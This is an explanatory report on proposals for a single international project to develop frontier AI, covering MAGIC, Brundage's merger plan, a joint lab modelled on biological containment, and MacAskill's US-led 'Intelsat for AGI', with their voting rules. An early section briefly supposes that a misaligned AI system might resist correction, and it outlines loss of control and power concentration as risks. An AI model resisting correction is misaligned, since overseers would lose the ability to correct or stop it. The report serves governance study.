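# A Single International AI Project: The Proposals, and Whether Its Safety Depends on Who Runs It

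## What a single international AI project would be

A single international AI project is a proposed organisation in which several governments would jointly develop the most advanced artificial intelligence, replacing the companies that now compete to do so. Researchers, officials and some heads of AI companies have proposed versions of the idea since 2017, often under the name "CERN for AI", after the European physics laboratory. The usual argument for it is that it would be safer, because a developer with no rivals could go slowly and stop when something looked wrong. The usual worry is that whoever controlled the project would have a great deal of power.

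### The technology and its dangers

The proposals concern *frontier models*, meaning AI models at or near the highest level of general capability at the time. Developers make one through a training run, in which they pass enormous amounts of data through a neural network on many thousands of specialised chips. The chips and the processing power they supply are called *compute*. The run adjusts billions of numbers, called the *model weights*, until the network performs well. Anyone who copies the weights has the model. A training run is slow and very expensive, but a thief who gains access to the weights can copy them quickly and for almost nothing, given enough storage.

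*Artificial general intelligence*, or AGI, is AI that can do essentially all the intellectual work people do, though some authors define it more strictly than others. *Superintelligence* is AI that greatly exceeds the best humans at almost all intellectual tasks. Some researchers expect the step from one to the other to be short, because AI research is itself intellectual work. If AI systems design better AI systems, which then do the same job faster, progress could become very fast. This is known as an *intelligence explosion*. In *Built for broad benefit*, a statement of OpenAI's plans by its chief executive and its chief scientist, Altman and Pachocki (2026) expect AI doing AI research to determine the pace of progress within a few years. They think that by March 2028 AI systems may be doing a significant fraction of OpenAI's own research. If progress does feed on itself, a lead of a few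 months could become impossible to close, which is a large part of why people care who develops AGI first.

*Misalignment* is a state in which an AI system pursues aims its developers did not intend. It can arise because training rewards good behaviour even when the system's reasons for it are ones its developers would not like. Misalignment is a nuisance in a weak system, but a strong one might resist correction. *Loss of control* is the outcome in which people can no longer correct or stop AI systems. In *power concentration*, the systems work as intended, and a person or small group uses them to gain lasting control over everyone else. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (Barnett and Scher, 2025), a research agenda from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, lists both outcomes as routes to catastrophe, along with misuse by malicious rogue actors and war between great powers. It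 calls power concentration "authoritarian lock-in".

### Four questions that divide the proposals

A *centralised project* is one organisation that does all or nearly all frontier AI development in some territory or in the world. An *international project* is a centralised project that the governments of several countries sponsor and oversee. Very different institutions could fit this definition, and four questions distinguish most of them.

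The safety argument for a single project depends heavily on whether governments would ban all other frontier development. Without a ban, the project would be one more competitor, and slowing down to run more tests would achieve little if a company in another country did not slow down too. Its supporters therefore need either a ban or a very large lead. A ban in turn needs *verification*, the means by which parties to an agreement check that others keep it. The Future of Life Institute (2024), a non-profit organisation that campaigns on AI risk, described two bodies for this purpose. One would monitor compute, and only countries that signed a verifiable commitment to safe practices could import chips in large numbers. The other, the "CERN for AI", would carry out frontier training runs in one facility and share the finished models under the monitoring body's supervision.

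The members could be all the major countries, a single alliance, or the European Union and its partners. A narrow membership is easier to assemble, but it excludes the strongest rival and gives it a new reason to speed up its own work. Some plans try to address this by proceeding in stages. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) proposes a partnership of the United States, its allies and private companies that starts with a pilot project, increases investment based on the results, and then absorbs the remaining projects. The plan leaves agreements with adversaries until the final stage.

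Each member state has two delegates on CERN's council, one for the government and one for the country's scientists, but only one vote, and decisions pass by simple majority. Chatham House, a London policy institute that also published a careful short chapter by Elliot Jones on the analogy between CERN and an AI project, treats this as a protection because no single member can abuse its position. The rule probably would not carry over to AI, because particle physics gives no member military or economic power. If a government whose companies already led AI development accepted one vote among two dozen, it would be giving up far more than CERN's founders did.

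The project could train its own frontier models, study the safety of models trained by others, or make applications for science and medicine. It could also be spread across several sites. The Geneva Centre for Security Policy (GCSP), which held a public debate on the idea, noted that the idea's backers had not settled whether they wanted a central facility, a distributed network or a way of sharing costs.

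### The meanings and history of "CERN for AI"

European governments founded CERN in 1954, after Niels Bohr and other leading physicists lobbied for a joint laboratory to help rebuild European science. It does basic research with equipment that no single country would pay for, most notably the Large Hadron Collider, and it does not forbid anyone else to build an accelerator. The name therefore fits a project that pools money and talent reasonably well, but it is a poor fit for a monopoly on a dangerous technology. The American plan of 1946 to put atomic energy under international control is a closer precedent for such a monopoly.

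Gary Marcus, a psychologist at New York University and a persistent critic of mainstream AI research, publicly suggested the idea in June 2017, at a United Nations summit in Geneva. *Panellists At UN* (Kenny, 2017) reports that Robert Opp of the World Food Programme then asked who would pay. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, said that such an institution would not need immense spending on equipment, and Marcus agreed. The following month, in the New York Times, Marcus wrote with envy of the physicists at CERN, with their thousands of scientists and billions of dollars. A later overview, *CERN for AI*, opens with that passage. Marcus wanted a large public research effort to get AI out of what he saw as a rut, and he did not propose giving it a monopoly on frontier development.

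The remark about equipment is now the most outdated. Researchers have since found that capability grows with the compute used in training, so a serious attempt costs more. The International Center for Future Generations, a think tank in Brussels, called for €35 billion over three years to give a European version of the laboratory competitive computing infrastructure.

By then, projects with little in common were using the label. The Simon Institute, a Geneva organisation that works on global governance, catalogued 14 prominent proposals and three existing projects that had used it. Some backers wanted a publicly funded counterweight to commercial laboratories, while others wanted an international institute to test models for safety, secure computing power for Europe, or a project to build frontier models jointly. Only the last of these could be an international project in the sense defined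 above, and only if it took over nearly all frontier work.

In *My recent lecture at Berkeley*, Miles Brundage, a former policy researcher at OpenAI, defends that most ambitious meaning. He would merge the existing frontier efforts into a single project and make it highly secure, safe and transparent. Combining security with transparency would set the project apart from CERN, which can publish its results freely because no one can do much harm with the mass of the Higgs boson. Publishing an AI model's weights would give the model to everyone, so the project would have to keep the weights secret while being open about its methods, decisions and test results.

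A safety research institute would be more modest. The version Chatham House examines would have its own data centres and staff but would not build frontier systems. It would get privileged access to companies' models and training data, and produce things companies have little reason to supply, such as robustness benchmarks and auditing tools. Ian Hogarth, who chaired Britain's AI Safety Institute, has argued for an international institution that does research in a controlled setting without the profit motive. His institution would be closer to a builder than to an auditor, which shows how easily the different meanings of an international project can be confused.

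The modest version would depend on the companies, because an institute without the most capable models must ask for them, and the companies want to keep their data and designs to themselves. Each copy it received would be another chance for the weights to leak. Good researchers may prefer to work where the newest systems are, and safety staff who leave a company for Geneva can no longer see what happens inside it. Jones raises all of these difficulties and adds that technical study of a model would catch only some of the risks, because others appear when people use it. He concludes that the idea is credible for a limited purpose but might still prove too expensive, too cumbersome or unnecessary. A more important limit for this report is that such an institute could advise the companies to stop but would have no power to stop them.

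In Europe, "CERN for AI" mostly means a project for catching up. CLAIRE, a confederation of European AI laboratories, wants publicly owned infrastructure together with cutting-edge research, and its *CERN for AI* says it has used the label since 2018. Ursula von der Leyen, president of the European Commission, took up the idea in her political guidelines of July 2024. The *CERN for AI* report by Juijn, Pataki and colleagues, which is the source of the €35 billion figure, presents the project as a way for the EU to gain influence over AI. Their laboratory would have trustworthy AI as its scientific mission and pursue several approaches. It would be open to like-minded countries outside the EU and share the benefits among participating governments and businesses. None of this would require American or Chinese companies to do anything. Such a laboratory might well find safer methods, and others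 might adopt them, but in the meantime it would add another competitor to the race.

Even Europeans disagree about which projects deserve to be called a "CERN for AI". The European Commission has compared InvestAI, its plan for public investment in AI, to CERN. *The European Commission is playing with words*, an article in the news service Science Business, replies that none of the Commission's initiatives follows the CERN model. It cites the same confederation of laboratories, now abbreviated CAIRNE, which attributes CERN's success to a treaty, purely public money, and independence from industry, from single nations and from bodies such as the Commission itself. Switzerland has launched the International Computation and AI Network (ICAIN), which pools compute, data and talent from partners around the world. ITU's *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025) notes that people also call this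 network a "CERN for AI", although it is decentralised by design.

Demis Hassabis, the co-founder of Google DeepMind, revived the use of the CERN label for a joint project to build AI. At the World Economic Forum in Davos in January 2026, a Bloomberg interviewer asked whether he would advocate a pause in the development of bigger models if every other large company agreed to one. "I think so," Hassabis said, adding that he had long hoped that, as AGI came near, the best minds would gather in an international equivalent of CERN and take "the final steps in a very rigorous scientific way", with philosophers, social scientists and economists among them. *Hassabis on the future of AI* (2026) reprints the exchange from the journalist Robert Wright's newsletter, along with Wright's comment that this is easy to say when nobody expects the others to agree. In the interview, Hassabis himself conceded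 that a pause by one company, one country or even the whole West would be no use unless the world agreed on at least some minimum standards, and that international cooperation was "a little bit tricky at the moment".

Hassabis's later proposal was smaller. *Hassabis wants a FINRA-style referee for frontier AI* (Constantin, 2026) reported that in July 2026 he called for an American-led standards body modelled on FINRA, which polices Wall Street brokers. It would vet frontier models before release and could slow the industry if necessary. By August he had moved away from the daily running of Google DeepMind and, according to *From Famagusta roots to AI's top table* (Cyprus Mail, 2026), was using the change to press for independent oversight. Under his July proposal, the companies would keep their models. His remarks at Davos are therefore better evidence of what he would like than of what he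 thinks governments will do.

### The position in December 2026

Private companies, most of them in the United States and China, develop the most advanced AI, and no international project exists. In their plan of June 2026, OpenAI's Altman and Pachocki write that there should "ultimately" be an international organisation to reduce catastrophic risk by helping to coordinate the leading AI efforts. One of its goals would be to let the world act together, "including slowing frontier development when needed", so that safety work can keep pace. Other company leaders have since called for a slowdown as well. The organisation would coordinate several developers, and the plan gives no date, membership or voting rule for it. Altman and Pachocki also want power spread widely and reject a future in which a few institutions control most of the capability, which suggests they would not favour a single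 builder. For the nearer term, OpenAI supports a leading role for the US government in setting common international standards.

### Competence and trustworthiness

*The people in charge* of an international project would be those who could start, stop, direct or deploy its AI systems, whatever their titles. They may not be the members of its governing council. A council that meets four times a year and relies on the director for its information may have less real control than the director, or than the engineers who control access to the model weights.

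Two qualities matter in such people. *Competence* is the ability to judge technical risk correctly and run the project accordingly. The people in charge would have to protect the weights from theft, decide whether a reassuring test result means that a system is safe or only that the test is weak, and decide whether to let AI systems take over more of the research. Competence is meant above all to prevent loss of control, because even a director who sincerely wants to benefit humanity can still misread the evidence and deploy a misaligned system.

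*Trustworthiness* is the disposition to use the project's power for its stated purpose, and not for oneself or one's faction, even when unobserved. It is meant to prevent power concentration. Technical skill does not help prevent this and may make it more likely, because the better the project's engineers become at making AI do what its operators want, the more depends on what the operators want. A project that solved misalignment completely would have removed one of the two disasters, but it would also have given the people in charge a perfectly obedient AI they could use to concentrate power.

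Failures of competence and failures of trustworthiness can overlap. An untrustworthy director, for example, might cause a loss of control by cutting safety tests short for private advantage. Among the other dangers that Barnett and Scher list, misuse by rogue actors depends largely on competence, because the project has to guard its models well to prevent it. War between great powers fits neither category well, because a country outside the project would act on its own guess about the members' intentions, and it might guess wrong even if the people in charge were both able and honest.

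## Proposals to put all frontier development into one laboratory

Proposals to put all the world's frontier AI development into one laboratory differ on how to do it. *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)* (Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis, 2023) proposes that governments create the laboratory by treaty and immediately ban frontier work everywhere else. Brundage proposes that companies and countries merge their efforts gradually, starting with security.

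### The case for a single laboratory

Many schemes for governing AI rely on auditors who test a model after its developer has finished it. Hausenloy and colleagues think this is too late, because an advanced system might improve rapidly during training. They point out that governments control biological weapons without waiting for someone to make them. They conclude that overseers would have to watch the training itself and be able to stop it. In their view, this requires a central facility, which would protect people only if nobody could train similar models elsewhere.

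Brundage starts with the shortage of skilled people. The best security engineer and the best safety researcher each help only one developer, which may not have the most capable models. He compares AI development to a world in which each building has a single builder, who lacks the time or expertise to do it well, while prize-winning architects warn that a construction mistake could kill everyone. The builders cannot team up because the law forbids it or they distrust each other's countries. He also argues that, in fairness, everyone should share in the benefits of superhuman AI because everyone bears its risk, and that its developer should answer to all of humanity and not to shareholders or the citizens of one country. He makes the usual argument that a project without close rivals could take its time, and adds that a small rival would fail to catch up even if it ignored safety altogether.

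Of these arguments, only the one about time requires a single developer, because it depends on keeping everyone else behind. Companies could test each other's models and share security work while remaining separate, and Brundage wants them to start that way.

### How MAGIC would work

MAGIC would be *exclusive*, *safety-focused*, *secure* and *collective*. It would be the only place in the world allowed to develop advanced AI, and its mandate would be to build models as safely as possible rather than as soon as possible. Its security would match that of the most closely guarded facilities on Earth. Member states would support it jointly and share what it produced.

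The exclusivity would come from a worldwide moratorium on training runs above a set amount of compute. In their notes, Hausenloy and colleagues suggest two thresholds. If a run exceeded the lower one, the "Frontier Threshold", the country where it took place would monitor it closely, require reports and audit it regularly. Governments would prohibit any run above the higher one, the "Horizon Threshold", by default. For the cap they suggest 10²⁴ operations, or a million billion billion. A thousand of Nvidia's H100 chips, a standard model in 2023, could do that many in about a month if each sustained 400 trillion operations a second, so the ban would have reached well beyond a few giant data centres.

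Member states would enforce the cap first through cloud-computing companies, which rent processing power to most AI developers. Each government would order the providers in its territory to block larger runs. Hausenloy and colleagues argue that this would need no new domestic monitoring, since providers already track the size of runs for billing and to enforce their terms of service. The members would check each other's compliance, perhaps with inspectors who could enter data centres. To make the cap last, they would also control the hardware by keeping a directory of advanced chips and refusing to export the chips, their designs or the machines that make them to countries that stayed out or broke the rules. Cloud providers could not block a developer that owns its data centres. Governments would have to inspect it directly, so the hardware controls would matter sooner than the plan suggests.

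A cap on compute also becomes less effective as researchers find ways to train equally capable models with less of it. Hausenloy and colleagues acknowledge this and propose lowering the threshold over time. That would keep the dangerous models inside the ban, but each reduction would also bring in more universities and ordinary businesses. Inspectors would have more places to check, and violations would be harder to detect.

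Most existing AI work would stay legal. The paper's examples are systems for medical imaging and fraud detection, which do one job in one field. However, the moratorium is based on the size of the training run, not the model's purpose, so a very large model for a single scientific task would be illegal outside MAGIC, while a small general-purpose chatbot would be legal. Hausenloy and colleagues accept that people could misuse models below the frontier, but they consider those models largely controllable because they act under human supervision. That was easier to believe in 2023 than it is now that developers sell models as agents that work for long periods on their own.

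Inside the laboratory, researchers would begin with models about as capable as GPT-4, which was then OpenAI's best model, and look for designs that match its abilities and are provably safe. If they succeeded, they would slowly move to more capable models. If they could not prove a model safe, they would stop building and wait for new evidence or a scientific breakthrough. Overseers could also abort a training run that showed signs of dangerous capabilities. The paper does not specify which signs would count, who would look for them, who would order the run stopped, or what a proof of safety would consist of. It also acknowledges having little empirical evidence for the safer designs that researchers would look for.

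One such design is the "cognitive emulation", a system that imitates human reasoning closely enough for people to predict its limits. Hausenloy and colleagues think that few customers would choose this or similar safer designs as long as anyone may build conventional models, which would be more powerful because they are trained with more compute. They see this as a further reason for the monopoly. The safety research could also be dangerous if it leaked, because a method that gets the same ability out of a smaller model could make the largest models much stronger. MAGIC would therefore vet its findings before sharing them, even with researchers from member countries.

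The laboratory's computers would have no connection to the internet, and its scientists would work in separate compartments, pass strict background checks and accept monitoring of their private lives. They would also sign secrecy agreements backed by prison sentences and promise not to do similar work after leaving. The site would be in a neutral country, such as Singapore. Hausenloy and colleagues cite the Manhattan Project, the American effort to build the atomic bomb, as evidence that such secrecy is possible. The project employed about 130,000 people at its peak, but some of them were Soviet spies, which weakens the example. Hausenloy and colleagues admit that a single secretive site might slow safety research, and they suggest a looser alternative, a network of fewer than ten laboratories, each with its own scientific direction.

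The benefits would go to every country that joined. MAGIC would first build narrow systems for science, like AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's program for predicting the shapes of proteins. It would share discoveries such as new medicines once it had checked that they were safe to release. Sharing discoveries is fairly easy because another country can use them at almost no extra cost. Controllable general-purpose systems would come later and bring much larger economic gains. The paper calls for an equitable division of those gains but gives no formula. Because the treaty would have broad membership but restrict access to the research, most members would give up frontier AI in return for results they could not inspect.

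Hausenloy and colleagues say much more about the project's researchers than about who would run it. Researchers would be selected on expertise, conflicts of interest, security checks and, as far as possible, a spread of nationalities. The United States and China might champion the project, and smaller states would gain real influence over the direction of AI. Yet the plan has no director, governing board or voting rule, and it does not assign the power to declare a model safe or to deploy one. They explicitly set aside political feasibility and the legal rules for enforcing the ban, though they imagine that the United States and a few other countries would impose national moratoria first and build the treaty on those. They are less explicit about leaving out who would be in charge, but that omission is probably more serious, because a monopoly leaves no second developer to expose or make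 up for its leaders' mistakes.

### Andrea Miotti's turn towards prohibition

One of the three authors, Andrea Miotti, worked at the AI company Conjecture when the paper came out. He now runs ControlAI, a non-profit that campaigns against superintelligence, and his main demand has changed from a joint laboratory protected by a moratorium to the moratorium itself. In *The AI Ban We Need* (2025), an article for TIME, he cited the depletion of the ozone layer as a threat that countries stopped by acting together. MAGIC had used the same example, but as a precedent for a laboratory as well as a ban. By June 2026, in *We Need an International Treaty to Ban Superintelligence*, he was calling for a treaty on the ground that no country has an interest in AI that could wipe out humanity. In September, *Governments Must Prohibit Superintelligent AI While We Still Can* (Miotti, 2026) urged governments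 to act now "instead of waiting for another warning shot".

Politicians had begun to take up the demand by then. *The Growing Push to Ban Superintelligent AI* (Perrigo, 2026), published two weeks before that article, reported on bills in the United States and Britain that would ban superintelligence. A guest commentary for RUSI, a London defence institute, proposes that Britain prohibit the development of superintelligence on its own soil and then assemble a coalition of states to prohibit it globally. This order of events is much like MAGIC's route to a treaty. A national ban may be attractive partly because a legislature can pass it by itself, whereas a joint laboratory has to wait for foreign partners.

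ControlAI's plan *A Narrow Path* still allows for joint development, but a ban on superintelligence comes first and has to work without it. In the first of the plan's three phases, countries would pass laws and set up institutions meant to prevent anyone from building superintelligence for 20 years. The second would add international institutions, so that the controls survived rivalry between states and attempts by rogue developers. Only in the third would humanity turn to the science needed for "transformative AI under human control". The plan includes a joint body called GUARD, which one reader on the forum LessWrong described as a variant of a Manhattan Project for AI with a focus on international stability and a ban on competitors.

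One reader of ControlAI's plan objected that governments cannot easily block better algorithms by watching large data centres, an objection that critics of MAGIC might also raise. Another disliked the plan's rule against AI systems that improve other AI systems. ControlAI replied that the rule covers only "found systems", which developers obtain by mathematical optimisation rather than write by hand, so it does not affect most software. The reader answered that developers obtain nearly all useful AI this way, including ChatGPT. He was right, and the exchange suggests that even a plan that postpones the laboratory would restrict a great deal of current research from the start.

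*A Note on AI for Medicine and Biotech* (2025), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), considers a single project under tight international control, with all other development banned, and concludes that by far the most likely result is that everyone dies. MIRI's researchers do not believe that a central group could align superintelligence any better than separate companies can. They grant that one project would be easier to shut down, but this helps only if the key decision-makers do so. They make a good argument that anyone who supports centralisation in the hope of getting a moratorium should campaign for the moratorium directly.

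A ban on superintelligence that ends once someone shows it to be safe may still lead to a laboratory. Dean Ball of the Foundation for American Innovation, as reported by the Marketing AI Institute, asks how anyone could prove superintelligence safe without building it. If nobody can, the ban requires an approved place to build it, presumably under a group of governments, and Ball considers that "the worst possible way to build superintelligence". His objection does not apply to a permanent ban, or to one that lasts until theory alone can settle whether superintelligence is safe. It does apply to MAGIC, which proposes an approved place to build.

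### Brundage's plan for a merger

Brundage proposes four steps, which he sums up as "The 5-4-5 Plan". The numbers are the highest levels on three published scales, for security of model weights, AI safety and capability, to be reached in that order. The order matters more to him than the timetable, because if companies pooled their knowledge of how to make AI more capable before they had secured it, reckless outsiders would probably steal the result. He expects the steps to overlap, with small trials of later ones along the way.

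In the first step of Brundage's plan, the members would design secure chips and data centres together. Today's largest AI data centres are not very secure, he says, and the secure ones that governments run are presumably much smaller. Chip buyers have little power to demand better protection from Nvidia while chips are so scarce, so governments would have to push for it. Companies might share a guarded site and its power supply but keep separate chips, which would let them cooperate before they trusted each other with their research. An agency such as America's National Security Agency could regularly attack the defences to test them. The step would succeed when nobody could remove the weights without a highly visible series of decisions involving many people. Brundage also wants protected channels for whistleblowers and the power to replace leaders after a serious breach, which MAGIC does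 not address.

In the second step, companies would work together on safety. They would try to break each other's models, use AI systems for safety research, and give outside scientists controlled access to study the most advanced models. They would also combine their policies on when it is safe to train a stronger model. Brundage wants public debate about how much risk to accept, and asks whether, for example, a one-in-a-million chance of catastrophe would be acceptable in exchange for the next level of capability.

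Then the members would pool their compute, engineers and trade secrets to take AI well beyond human ability, with rigorous tests at set milestones. Brundage calls this the most dangerous step if done carelessly, though he thinks even a fairly reckless version might be safer than the present course. In the fourth step, they would spread the benefits by applying the project's best system to global problems, offering limited remote access to it, and releasing weaker versions more freely.

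Brundage says much less than the MAGIC paper does about stopping everyone else. His plan would not cover smaller and slower AI projects, and at first a country that stayed out might be able to continue frontier work legally. The project would depend on its lead, which it would protect by dividing its secrets among separate teams and using intelligence services to watch for rivals. If safety work fell behind, the project could slow down, but Brundage concedes that the strength of outsiders might limit how much and for how long.

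Companies would have reason to join, since a merger might protect them from harsh regulation or nationalisation if governments came to see the industry as reckless. Chipmakers, energy suppliers and builders could expect large orders. The firms and their staff would gain prestige, and some people might take part because they thought it right. Poorer countries would want a firm commitment to share the benefits, and rival powers might welcome a smaller military threat from each other's AI.

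Brundage suggests that the project start with one company assigning it 1 per cent of its compute. A second company would match that, the first would then raise its share to 3 per cent, and so on. Members could also make conditional promises that bind them only once enough others have signed. If done well, this would mean that nobody has to take a great commercial or military risk all at once.

Brundage leaves several questions open. Military use is among the points he is least sure of. He would prefer a civilian project but wonders whether it should include defensive work. The project might become a huge and ineffective bureaucracy, and someone would have to plan in advance how to wind it down. He would like the United States to lead and eventually every country to take part, but he admits that trust between Washington and Beijing is very low or absent. He does not explain how the project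 would sell its inventions, and he is not certain that the plan is the right one overall. To address the danger that the project would concentrate power, he proposes keeping the technology in one place but spreading decisions about it widely, with some made by people chosen at random.

### A laboratory modelled on biological containment

*A Joint International AI Lab* (Cass-Beggs, da Mota and Reddy, 2025) considers how countries might design a joint laboratory if they became willing to cooperate on an ambitious scale, and weighs this against an "AGI Manhattan Project" within one country. Cass-Beggs, da Mota and Reddy work with the Centre for International Governance Innovation, a Canadian think tank. They use a different institution as their model for the laboratory's governance, drawing on the operating procedures and decision-making of Biosafety Level 4 laboratories, the sealed facilities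 where scientists handle the deadliest viruses. The joint laboratory would have to protect its research details from leaks and intruders, and would need emergency measures to detect and respond to global security threats from advanced AI.

*Framework Convention on Global AI Challenges*, an earlier treaty proposal by Cass-Beggs, Clare and colleagues, shows more clearly how the laboratory would fit into a wider system. The treaty would sort AI by risk, and states would prohibit AI of extreme risk and allow work on AI of very high risk only inside an international joint laboratory. A council, a commission, an agency and a system for settling disputes would operate alongside it. The laboratory would have a narrower job than MAGIC, because some AI would be too dangerous even for the laboratory to develop, and someone outside it could presumably decide which AI that is.

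The biological comparison is useful for the early stages of work. Staff in such a facility assume that a sample is dangerous and have containment ready before it arrives, which is how Brundage would like developers to treat model weights. The comparison helps less with deployment, which would be the AI laboratory's most important decision. Staff at a virus laboratory share vaccines and knowledge and never intend to release the virus, whereas the members of an AI laboratory would be paying for a system they eventually hoped to use. There are also dozens of these biological facilities, under many governments, so they are not a model for a monopoly.

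### Merging rivals or starting afresh

An obvious objection to Brundage's plan is that merging competing companies is harder than founding a new institution. CERN's founders had no commercial rivals to absorb. AI companies have investors who paid for a chance at enormous profits, and their research methods are valuable largely because competitors lack them. Competition law is another obstacle because it often forbids rivals to coordinate. Brundage, who is not a lawyer, suspects that governments would have to grant special permission, because the law contains no exception for safety. The philosopher Nick Bostrom's *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI* proposes leaving development inside corporations and opening their shares to investors worldwide, partly because this fits existing incentives better.

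Goldstein and Salib (2025), in *The Case for a Joint U.S.-China AI Lab*, propose a version of the fresh start in which the two governments would jointly back the best AI laboratory in the world. No company would have to surrender its secrets to a competitor. But the new laboratory would have to become the best, and the companies would already have most of the people, chips and practical knowledge it needed. It could hire their staff and outbid them for hardware, or governments could ban their frontier work, as in MAGIC, on the expectation that talent would follow exclusive access to the most powerful computers. Either course would take from the companies much of what a merger would ask them to contribute, with less of their consent. Without either, the new laboratory would have to compete with companies that had started earlier.

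A fresh start is easier to agree on, but a merger is more likely to produce a laboratory at the frontier. Brundage's gradual method makes the first contributions easy, because a company can lend 1 per cent of its chips and keep its best ideas to itself. As the shared project approached the frontier, however, the leading company would have the most to lose by handing over the rest, and it could hold up everyone else by refusing. One reader of ControlAI's plan suggested that GUARD could win over the industry by selling stock and subscriptions. That might work, but shareholders would then expect growth from a body that was meant to be free to stop development.

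The leading companies have little reason to complete a merger without pressure from governments. A company that expected nationalisation or a ban would find a merger on good terms attractive. The governments that applied the pressure would then have a strong claim to run the merged laboratory, although they would still depend on the companies' engineers to operate it.

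## Proposals for a project led by the United States and its allies

The MAGIC proposal left open who would run its laboratory. The philosopher William MacAskill answers much of that question in *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026), a note published by Forethought, the research organisation he works for. He proposes that the United States lead the project and own just over half of it, with a few allies as junior partners. He gives the percentage of votes that each group of countries would hold and includes a draft treaty in plain English. He calls the project "Intelsat for AGI", after the international organisation that built the first worldwide network of communications satellites.

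### Intelsat for AGI

MacAskill's first aim is political feasibility, and most of the design follows from it. Next, he wants the project to have at least a short monopoly on AGI so that it could slow down during an intelligence explosion, when even a pause of a few months might be very valuable. He also wants to prevent any single country from controlling superintelligence. He thinks achieving the last two aims would bring most of the benefit.

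The nine founding members would be the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, the Netherlands, Germany, Japan and South Korea. The first five already share secret intelligence through the Five Eyes arrangement. The other four are essential to the supply of advanced chips, which gives them bargaining power. MacAskill leaves out Taiwan, where TSMC makes chips that nobody else can yet replace, to make it easier for China to join later. In a footnote to the newsletter edition, Forethought's *An international project to develop AGI*, he suggests that Taiwan could invest as "Chinese Taipei", the name it uses at the World Trade Organization, and perhaps pay less for its shares in exchange for chip factories. He admits that the list is unjust to most of the world's population, but argues that it may be the only feasible way to give other countries any real say over AGI.

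Members would pay for the project in proportion to their shares and stop frontier training outside it. The draft treaty sets the limit for outside training at 10²⁷ operations, a thousand times the cap suggested for MAGIC, and the project could change this limit. A member could exceed it if the project approved and could verify that the new model was not gaining the ability to automate AI research. MacAskill evidently worries less about large models themselves than about someone outside the project starting an intelligence explosion.

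The project would hire one or more existing companies, such as Anthropic, OpenAI or Google DeepMind. It would pay for training runs perhaps three or ten times larger than they would otherwise attempt, which would give them a reason to take part and put the project well ahead of everyone else. The larger runs would also bring AGI sooner. MacAskill accepts this because he expects AI systems to do much of the safety research once they are good enough, so he values extra time at that stage more than extra time now. The plan works only if the project does slow down at that stage. If its leaders used their advantage to press on, the members would have funded an earlier arrival of the danger without gaining the extra time for safety research.

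A country that stayed out but did no frontier training and did not attack members would be "in good standing". It would receive some of the profits, cheap but restricted access to the models, the right to trade in AI products, and a promise from the members not to use AI to violate its sovereignty. Any other non-member would lose all AI-related trade with the members. These terms might well persuade a country with no AI industry, which would give up nothing it had, but would be less likely to persuade one that could already build frontier models, because it could supply itself.

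MacAskill argues that the United States might agree to such a project because its allies would share the cost, contribute researchers and promise it first claim on scarce chips. The allies could also threaten to withhold chip-making machines or to build a rival project, as European countries built Airbus partly to avoid an American monopoly in airliners. He advises them to form a bloc before negotiating. He concedes that many of these threats look far-fetched today and would become believable only if governments thought that AGI was close. An international project is therefore most likely if American leaders come to expect an intelligence explosion, but he thinks they will more probably see AI as on the scale of electricity or the internet.

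### The voting rule

The United States would hold 52 per cent of the shares, and the other eight founders would hold 15 per cent between them. Countries in good standing would receive another 10 per cent, half divided equally and half by population. Later buyers, including companies, could buy the remaining 23 per cent in stages, which would help to pay for successive training runs. Votes would be proportional to shares, except that shares owned by companies and individuals would carry no votes.

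Most decisions would need a simple majority, so the United States, with 52 of a possible 100 votes, would win them even if every other country voted against it. MacAskill argues that the project cannot succeed without the United States, which would probably not accept a smaller share. He also thinks the most likely alternative is American control with no foreign votes.

Major decisions need two-thirds of the votes and the agreement of two-thirds of the founders. Two-thirds of the votes sounds like a real obstacle for a country with 52 per cent of the shares. But shares without votes drop out of the total, and this raises the American proportion:

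| Who votes | Total votes | American share | Two-thirds without allies? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Founders only | 67 | 78% | Yes |
| Founders and countries in good standing | 77 | 68% | Yes |
| Founders and later buyers, if all are countries | 90 | 58% | No |
| All of these | 100 | 52% | No |

The United States has a two-thirds majority by itself as long as no more than 78 votes exist. It is unclear whether countries in good standing would vote. The draft treaty makes votes proportional to equity, which these countries would own, but it lists influence over decisions as a benefit for members only. If they do not vote, the United States would keep its two-thirds majority unless other countries bought more than 11 of the 23 remaining shares. If they do vote, it would lose that majority once other countries bought a little more than one share. Shares sold to companies create no votes, so an American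 government that wanted to keep its majority would have a reason to prefer companies as buyers.

The number of founders is mainly what limits US control. Passing a proposal takes two-thirds of the nine founders, or six votes, so the United States would need five of its eight partners, and any four could block it. Even with all the other Five Eyes countries, it would be one vote short and would need Germany, Japan, South Korea or the Netherlands. The allies could not pass anything without the United States, however, because it can veto any proposal.

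The draft treaty leaves out this check, on which most of the allies' power depends. It requires two-thirds of the vote share for a major decision but does not mention the number of founders. If only founders voted, the United States could choose the company that builds AGI, decide when to deploy it and amend the treaty, even if all eight allies were opposed. The omission is probably an oversight, since MacAskill describes his specifics as almost certainly wrong somewhere.

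Much also depends on which decisions count as major. The treaty's list covers constraints on the "model spec", which sets out how the AI should behave, as well as deployment, the release of weights and which countries are in good standing. It does not include the budget, the choice of the project's head or the amount of compute set aside for safety research. It is also unclear whether "deployment" includes using a new model inside the project to do AI research. The project's scaling policy, which would be adopted by two-thirds of the votes, might cover internal use. If it did not, the United States could perhaps start an intelligence explosion by an ordinary vote.

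One of MacAskill's arguments for a coalition of democracies has the same weakness. He argues that few leaders of democracies want to become dictators, so the median leader in a group is much less likely to want to become one than a leader picked at random. The argument works for decisions in which the median leader has a say, but on ordinary matters the American president's representative would outvote all the others. MacAskill would add physical safeguards against an American takeover, including kill switches for all founders and weights encrypted in separately held parts, but he suspects that the United States would refuse the kill switches.

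### MacAskill's doubts

MacAskill compares his proposed allied project with three alternatives. A project run by the US government alone could move faster and keep secrets more easily, but it would put fewer limits on one country's power. A United Nations project would be more legitimate and more likely to include China, but harder to set up and vulnerable to deadlock in the Security Council. Regulated private companies would spread power more widely and probably innovate more, but they would race each other. He tentatively prefers the allied project, but worries that it would be a very unusual way to govern anything, and that it might make worse decisions and concentrate more power than well-regulated private companies would.

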